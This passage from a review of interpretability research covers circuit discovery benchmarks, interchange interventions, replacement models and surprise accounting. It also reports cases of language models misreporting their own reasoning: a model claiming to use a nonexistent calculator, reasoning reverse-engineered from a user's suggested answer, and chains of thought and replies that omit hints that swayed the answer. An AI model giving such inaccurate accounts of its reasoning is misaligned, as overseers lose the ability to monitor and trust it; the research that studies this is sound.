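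Some of this disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network compiled from a known algorithm, so they knew how it worked. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Ablating this connection with zeros destroys that information and breaks the network, but ablating it with activations from another string changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three automatic search methods that ablated with activations from another string had seemed to fail when they missed it. When Miller and colleagues counted only the connections that matter under this type of ablation, and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered the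 circuit perfectly.

Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions. Researchers can reasonably decide this and state their choice. A score that changes with the order of averaging is harder to justify.

*MIB* standardised many of these choices. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit by replacing activations with those from a fixed alternative input. They also measured each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, so that researchers couldn't report only the size with the best score. One of their two scores is the average distance between f and 1 across the sizes, so zero is ideal. Random circuits for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 scored 0.75.

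The type of ablation still mattered in the search for circuits. One fast method estimates the effect of ablating each connection and keeps the connections with the largest effects. In GPT-2, it scored 0.03 when the search used activations from an alternative input and 0.29 when it used averages, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search with alternative inputs was more like the test. They also tried the methods on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the search with averages scored 0.78 and the search with alternative inputs scored 0.73. This is a small gap on a single network, but it suggests that part of the large advantage of alternative inputs in GPT-2 came from searching and testing in the same way.

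Measuring each connection's effect exactly, without the fast approximation, did even worse on the known circuit, scoring 0.28 against 0.44 for random circuits. In GPT-2, the exact method had achieved a nearly perfect 0.02 on the other score. The method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the failure. It also considers only one connection at a time. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, ablating one of them has no effect, and the search may discard both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes combining ablation with a second intervention, which starts from a run on a corrupted input and restores individual activations. Restoring either of these two components brings back the answer. Ablation is still useful when the network needs both components, because ablating one breaks the answer while restoring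 only one has no effect.

Search methods have continued to improve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a shared task built on *MIB*, the entries that did well at finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. But scoring a circuit on two names tests very little of what a language model computes, since the model also assigns a probability to every other word. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of the network that best approximates its full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the most likely next words. So how large a circuit has to be depends on how much of the output it has to match.

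### Swapping activations between runs

A circuit says where a computation happens but not what the computation is. To test a claim about the algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's state from one run into another. Suppose the claim is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to at school, by adding the ones digits, noting whether to carry a 1, and adding the tens digits and the carry. *MIB* tests this as follows:

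1. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47. There is nothing to carry, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, where the carry would normally be 1, but set it to 0. The answer is now 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the network on 30 + 47 and record the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the run continue.

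If the network outputs 32, it matches the algorithm's output, which is evidence that those activations hold the carry. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of sums. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two outputs match.

A network may spread the carry across thousands of neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then swap one or a few of those coordinates. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the coordinates to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in training.

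For simple multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues tested whether a model first works out the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up its letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy at the best layer was 91% for the position and 100% for the letter. Accuracy was much lower for the carry used when adding numbers, at 65% in Llama's best layer and chance level in Gemma 2 2B. Either these models don't use a carry, or they represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. The tests included only questions that the model had answered correctly, so even a perfect score would not explain the model's mistakes.

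### Replacement models and their errors

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to look for mechanisms without proposing one first. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron then processes each position separately. The researchers replaced these blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute trained to imitate the blocks' outputs using features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often describe what a feature responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output.

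The replacement often fails even the modest requirement of giving the same output as the original model. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the paper, reports that the largest transcoder led to the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of prompts.

To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, the researchers therefore use a corrected version of the replacement model. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original block's. If the block outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, the error term is 3. The corrected version gives exactly the same answer as the original on this prompt however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness.

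The error terms appear in the graph as separate nodes, beside the features and the input words, as in the graphs computed by *circuit-tracer*, a PyPI package for this method. Arrows lead out of an error node but not into it. The graph therefore shows that the missing 3 affected the answer, but not what produced the 3 or how the 3 would have changed if an earlier feature had been different. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, because the attention patterns are copied. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph explains little of that answer.

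Small errors would not show that the transcoder follows the network's steps either, since it might reach the right numbers through different steps, and penalties that keep most features inactive can themselves produce wrong mechanisms. A better check is to use the software to set a feature to any value and observe how the model's output changes. If the graph shows that a feature strongly promotes a word, but suppressing the feature makes no difference, the graph is wrong.

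### Many explanations for one network

Two explanations that contradict each other might both pass all these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

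They first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, with everything else deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. They tested two of them, looking for groups of neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step, and found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network. All 159 had perfect interchange intervention accuracy,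 and they included matches for both algorithms.

The number of circuits may partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit passed if it could compute XOR by itself, which doesn't show that the full network relies on it. If a network has two separate parts that each compute XOR, both will pass, and an accurate explanation should mention both. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the interventions that were supposed to rule out false algorithms.

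When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each gate, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

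Large language models may be different, since they have to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They found the same problem in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because many of the explanations are about equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and include a justification for anything left out.

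Another response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. However, the number of explanations would matter for ARC's proposed anomaly detection, because it flags a new input if any acceptable explanation fails to cover it. Each additional acceptable explanation can therefore add false alarms but never remove one.

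### When almost any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for each network, but they had to match specific groups of neurons to specific steps. A more flexible alignment map makes the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

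- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps to occur in the right order.

The proof works because the alignment map can compute the algorithm itself. Every layer still contains all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would output after a given swap, and produce activations that make the network give the same output. The network's output will then match the algorithm's every time, whatever the network was computing before the intervention.

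Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then chooses one. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy, although these models had learned nothing. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less perfectly, and these never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training.

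Not every attempt succeeded. In another task, where a network had to compare two pairs of inputs, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first input and works out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps they trained were not powerful enough.

Testing the map on new cases is one safeguard. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names, and its accuracy on other names was low. A map that captured a real step in the model's reasoning should have worked for the new names too. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about which algorithm a network implements are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. However, the flexible maps did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar, so this safeguard works only if the test cases differ enough from the training cases.

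Another safeguard is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, as directions in the space of activations, and growing evidence suggests that they sometimes don't. We may therefore miss real mechanisms if we allow only simple maps, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance that risk against the risk of inventing false mechanisms with complicated maps.

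### Linear maps can also mislead

A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps are not safe either. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but has no outgoing connections and so can't affect the output. A linear alignment map can still have a coordinate that combines this neuron with the direction in which the model represents singular and plural. If we copy this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference in gender shifts the activations towards the plural. The model then writes "are", and the test seems to show that it uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

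Real models already contain many such directions, so nobody has to add a neuron. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on Pythia 1B to find this absurd rule about gender and verbs. Rotations alone had a modest effect, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates had a strong one.

They then looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. But when they removed the two coordinates from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on those coordinates for carrying, it should have got many more sums wrong, though the test isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

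Sutter and colleagues also plotted what happens as the two coordinates vary. For the carry, one direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, while the model's answer changed only along a perpendicular direction. The model does follow the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, and for that rule the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

This makes it harder to interpret progress on *MIB*, which predicted that only a real advance would beat its results on the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods with non-linear components scored substantially higher at locating variables in the shared task later that year. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those methods found variables that rotations miss or whether the maps did some of the computation themselves.

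In an earlier dispute about a similar problem, Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can work by activating a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, and that explanations based on such swaps are illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make an explanation false. They added that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to control the model, but someone who concluded from the swap that gender determines the verb would be wrong about ordinary sentences. They could discover the mistake without looking inside the model, because a competent model still writes "is" when they change "the man next to the counter" to "the woman next to the counter".

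## Must a language model's account of its own answer match its computation?

We can also ask a language model how it reached an answer, and it will reply in plain English. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Either text is much easier to read than a graph of features. But a model can learn to write convincing explanations by imitating the ones in its training data, whether or not they match its own computation.

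A language model's explanation can influence its answer only if the model writes the explanation first. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer is therefore part of the input to the answer, although it may have little effect on it. An explanation written after the answer can still be true, but unless the model makes a lucky guess, it needs some information about what it computed earlier.

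*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that written reasoning is hard to check directly against the model's mechanisms, so most researchers test something weaker.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct checks of whether a model's account matches its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

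They then traced the computation with a replacement model of the kind described earlier, and found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

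The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The model's explanation is correct about the last digit, since 6 and 9 do give a 5. But in the graph, the tens digit comes from the rough estimate rather than from a carried 1.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Claude itself. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the last-digit path. The evidence that it never carries a 1 is weaker, because the graph leaves out part of the computation.

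Someone who believed the model's explanation would still predict its answers to other addition problems, because both methods give correct sums. The methods should differ only in their mistakes. Forgetting to carry causes errors only in problems that need a carry, while a rough estimate could be too far off in any problem.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three examples of written reasoning. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. It wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had indeed worked out the square root of 64.

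In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no real calculation, so the model was probably guessing.

In the last example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to arrive at the new one. In the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

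In the last example, the model went on to multiply the 0.8 by 5, so changing the 0.8 to 0.6 would probably have changed the final answer to 3. A test that edits the written steps would show that this step mattered, but not that the number came from the user. So the answer can depend on a written step even when the text leaves out where that step came from.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which written reasoning can fail to match the computation, each of which needs its own test:

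- The model may have settled on an answer already and then written reasons for it. To detect this, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, while the words themselves describe something else. In an extreme case, a row of dots would do as well. Researchers delete or alter steps and check whether the answer gets worse.
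- The choice of words may carry information that a reader can't see. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact wording mattered.

Lanham and colleagues tried the second kind of test in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their finding that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answers didn't depend on all of the text. But a model may also reach the correct answer by correcting an inserted error, which requires using the text.

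### Planted hints

The most common test is the first one, and it usually works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of these changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 200 answers change and the reasoning acknowledges the hint for 80 of them, the score is 40%.

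Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, showing that language models could follow superficial cues, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and then write reasoning that never mentioned them. Later tests used reasoning models, models trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the best-known results, which come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25%, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 39%.

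Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored the reasoning by having Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether it depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three other models voted on the cases where it found none.

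| Model | Phrase search, then vote | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 85% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 73% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80% | 57% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75% | 63% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72% | 81% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 67% | 56% |
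| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37% | 40% |

The choice of judge makes a large difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with one judge and seventh with the other. For hints about a professor's opinion, the average score was 54% with Claude as judge and 97% with the phrase search. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds passes the phrase search, but may not pass with Claude as judge. Young didn't compare either method with human judgements, so it's hard to say which is more accurate.

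With Claude as judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the new judge was more generous. These scores therefore can't show whether reasoning has become more faithful over time.

The type of hint also mattered, and a high acknowledgement rate for one kind didn't carry over to others. With Claude as judge, models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of hints that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged about 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

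Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply to the user. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. Replies may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A user who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

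There is less public evidence about the newest models. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's automated tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its latest models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. The two companies measure faithfulness differently, and no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of failure.

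Mayne and colleagues object that planted hints work only while models are easy to mislead. As models improve, they follow fewer bad hints, so the test has fewer cases to score. This is a fair concern, but the models Young tested still switched to the suggested answer between 20% and 45% of the time.

The hint also may not have caused every change. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model's answers worse. Some answers may therefore have changed to the suggested option for another reason, and reasoning that didn't mention the hint could then have been correct. The test also checks only one cause, so a chain of thought can acknowledge the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

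Tests without planted hints look for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes both to "Is A larger than B?" and to "Is B larger than A?", with different reasoning each time. At least one answer is wrong, and something other than the stated reasoning probably favours "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that, on ordinary test questions, reasoning models were more faithful than others but still not entirely faithful.

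### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues use a less demanding standard, called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation meets it if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the explanation passes this test, even though some birds can't fly.

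In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to free-text explanations. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes, with the explanation that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it gave the opposite answer.

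They scored each explanation on precision and generality. Precision is how often the model gave the answer that the explanation implies for a related question. If an explanation implies answers to eight related questions and the model gives six of them, the explanation's precision is 75%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

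On yes-or-no questions, average precision was about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). It also differed little between explanations given before the answer and those given after it. For GPT-4, it was 81% before and 84% after. Reasoning that comes first can influence the answer, but it wasn't a better guide to the model's other answers.

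Precision can be high even when a reader would have predicted the answers just as well without the explanation. Later studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also make this comparison, and their score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves.

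An explanation can improve a reader's predictions of a model's answers without containing any information about the model. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a good calculus lesson, which will help a reader predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus right. The study therefore used questions without objectively correct answers, such as moral dilemmas. It tested two small models, and on average no type of explanation, including the models' own, helped GPT-4 predict the models' answers.

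Results for newer models are mixed. Mayne and colleagues found gains in all 18 models, and the gains held when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. They also describe the result of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) as positive. That study tested both people and language models as predictors.

The gains varied widely by task, with a score of 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that it should avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.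 The related question changed only the victims' gender, so the test revealed that the explanation had left gender out.

Some of the remaining error is unrelated to the explanations, because Qwen3-32B sometimes answers the same question differently on different runs. Even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer to each question would score only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

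Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had less success with a different set of questions. They used an AI system to look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When they renamed max and min to a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names caused most of the mistakes.

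Karvonen and colleagues then asked predictor models whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about the effects of edits were often wrong. Three tools that describe a model's activations did not help the predictors. One of them, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without linking them as cause and effect. So even an accurate description of what is active inside a model may not help anyone predict what the model will do.

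Both sets of results can be right. Mayne and colleagues mostly used short profiles of facts such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and an explanation can easily name the facts that seem important. Karvonen and colleagues chose surprising behaviour, and a model is unlikely to write that a variable's name misled it. Explanations may therefore be least useful when a model behaves surprisingly, which is when people most need them.

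The two groups also disagree about whether models have private knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues argue that they do, because a model's own explanations have a small advantage over another model's. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour no better than another model trained on the same examples did. The tasks are different, so neither result rules out the other.

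An explanation can also omit the real cause and still predict well if the cause it gives is correlated with the real one. Suppose a model rejects loan applications from certain postcodes, but always explains that the applicant's income is too low. If 90% of applicants from those postcodes have low incomes and 90% of other applicants don't, the explanation correctly predicts 90% of the decisions. We would need to compare applicants with the same income but different postcodes to find the omission. Mayne and colleagues' method would include some of these pairs, because it compares cases that differ in at most two facts. But nobody can make such a comparison for a cause they haven't thought of and that isn't recorded in the data.

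*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites a more general objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour. That definition is enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a model would diagnose an older patient differently, but not for the vault example, where an ordinary night and the night of the theft differ only in the computation. Checking a written explanation against the computation requires a separate account of that computation, and Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

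## How is an explanation's length weighed against what it explains?

To choose between explanations of different lengths, we need to know whether each extra detail is worth the bits it takes to state. In 2024, ARC proposed a way to work this out, which it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, and a lower total is better. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation. If the explanation gives probability p to something that happened, log₂(1/p) bits of surprise remain. A detail is worth including if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

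### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's main example is the circuit of logic gates mentioned at the start. It has two halves, which take the same eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs, with four gates in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any input to a gate may first pass through a NOT, which flips it. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

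With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE 75% of the time, so each TRUE now carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise. All 256 carry 106.25 bits, almost 150 fewer than without the explanation. Adding the one bit for the explanation brings the total to 107.25 bits.

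The NOTs also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. The first layer has eight such pairs, and in each pair exactly one input passes through a NOT. In the other seven pairs, including the one that enters the last gate, either both inputs do or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs could have followed the other rule, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, or 16 with the OR gate.

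The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but only slightly. In the first layer, the paired inputs are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. We haven't yet looked at the gates they enter, so we presume that each is an AND or an OR at random. Take one gate with inputs a and b and its counterpart with inputs NOT a and NOT b:

- If one is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are exact opposites, so they are never both TRUE.
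- If both are ANDs, they are never both TRUE either.
- If both are ORs, they are both TRUE half the time.

Averaged over the four equally likely combinations of gates, both outputs are TRUE 1/8 of the time, compared with 1/4 if they were independent, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The correlation halves again in each of the next two layers, so it is only −0.125 at the last gate.

This raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%, which saves about 0.059 bits per input, or 15.08 bits over 256 inputs. The pattern itself takes 15 bits, so the total falls only slightly, to 107.17 bits.

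The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so describing this takes 7 more bits. Now each pair has exactly opposite outputs, and the correlation stays at −1 through all the layers, so the bottom half always outputs the negation of the top half. Since "X or not X" is always true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

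| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The two patterns are useful only together. If we pointed out the ANDs and ORs without the NOTs, we would use 7 more bits and save nothing, because a NOT on either half's output would be equally likely to be present or absent, which on average cancels any correlation between the halves. So someone improving an explanation one pattern at a time would have almost nothing to guide them from 107 bits down to 23.

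### When to stop looking

In this case we have good reason to doubt that a cleverer explanation would need only 12 bits instead of 23, because we know how ARC built the circuit. ARC chose the top half at random, copied it with everything negated, and joined the halves with an OR. A random circuit of the same shape would meet all 23 conditions about once in 8.4 million (2²³) tries.

ARC generalises this into a stopping rule. Selecting one option out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimisation, whether a person or a training process selects it. If an explanation's total surprise matches the bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total is much higher, we have probably missed some structure.

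The rule is only approximate, because the 23-bit explanation specifies slightly more than it needs to. For example, if two corresponding gates are OR(a, b) and OR(NOT a, NOT b), at least one of them still outputs TRUE. In each of the seven pairs, only one of the four combinations of gates would break the argument (which one depends on the NOTs). Ruling out that combination takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, per pair instead of 1, which lowers the total to about 19 bits. But this shorter explanation relies on a weaker version of the same pattern, and we haven't discovered anything new about the circuit.

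In this example, the best explanation is also a proof, but that won't always be so. Some circuits compute cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can find a pattern in the outputs. For those circuits, we probably can't do better than to treat the output as random and accept the surprise that remains.

The example also assumes that somebody has checked all 256 inputs. For a real network, we would only know the results of some tests. Suppose we have tried n inputs and the output was TRUE each time. The OR gate alone gives a total of 1 + 0.415n bits, and the full pattern gives 23 bits whatever n is. The full pattern is therefore the better explanation once we have tried 54 inputs, and it correctly implies that the other 202 will also give TRUE. Similarly, if a network never did something dangerous in a million tests, we could look for the best explanation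 of that record and use it to estimate how likely the dangerous behaviour is on other inputs.

The same arithmetic shows that the third row of the table is a near tie only because of the circuit's size. Without the pattern of gates, the pattern of NOTs is worth its 15 bits only if we have tried at least 255 inputs.

### Lookup tables and shorter programs

A lookup table, which lists every input with its output, is sometimes the best explanation available, even though it seems like the opposite of one. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 1,000 names to label it "yes" or "no", and train a network until it gets every label right. A table of the labels takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. No rule connects the names with the labels, so we can't expect another explanation to have a lower total of length and surprise, and by ARC's standard the table is good enough.

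Now suppose the label is "yes" whenever the name begins with a vowel. The table still takes 1,000 bits, but an explanation of how the network detects the first letter would probably take far fewer, so the table is no longer adequate. Whether a table is an adequate explanation therefore depends on whether the network has learned something more general.

Statisticians have long used similar sums to choose between models of a dataset. ARC compares its score with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for having many parameters and for fitting the data badly. Minimum description length is even closer to ARC's score. It selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model.

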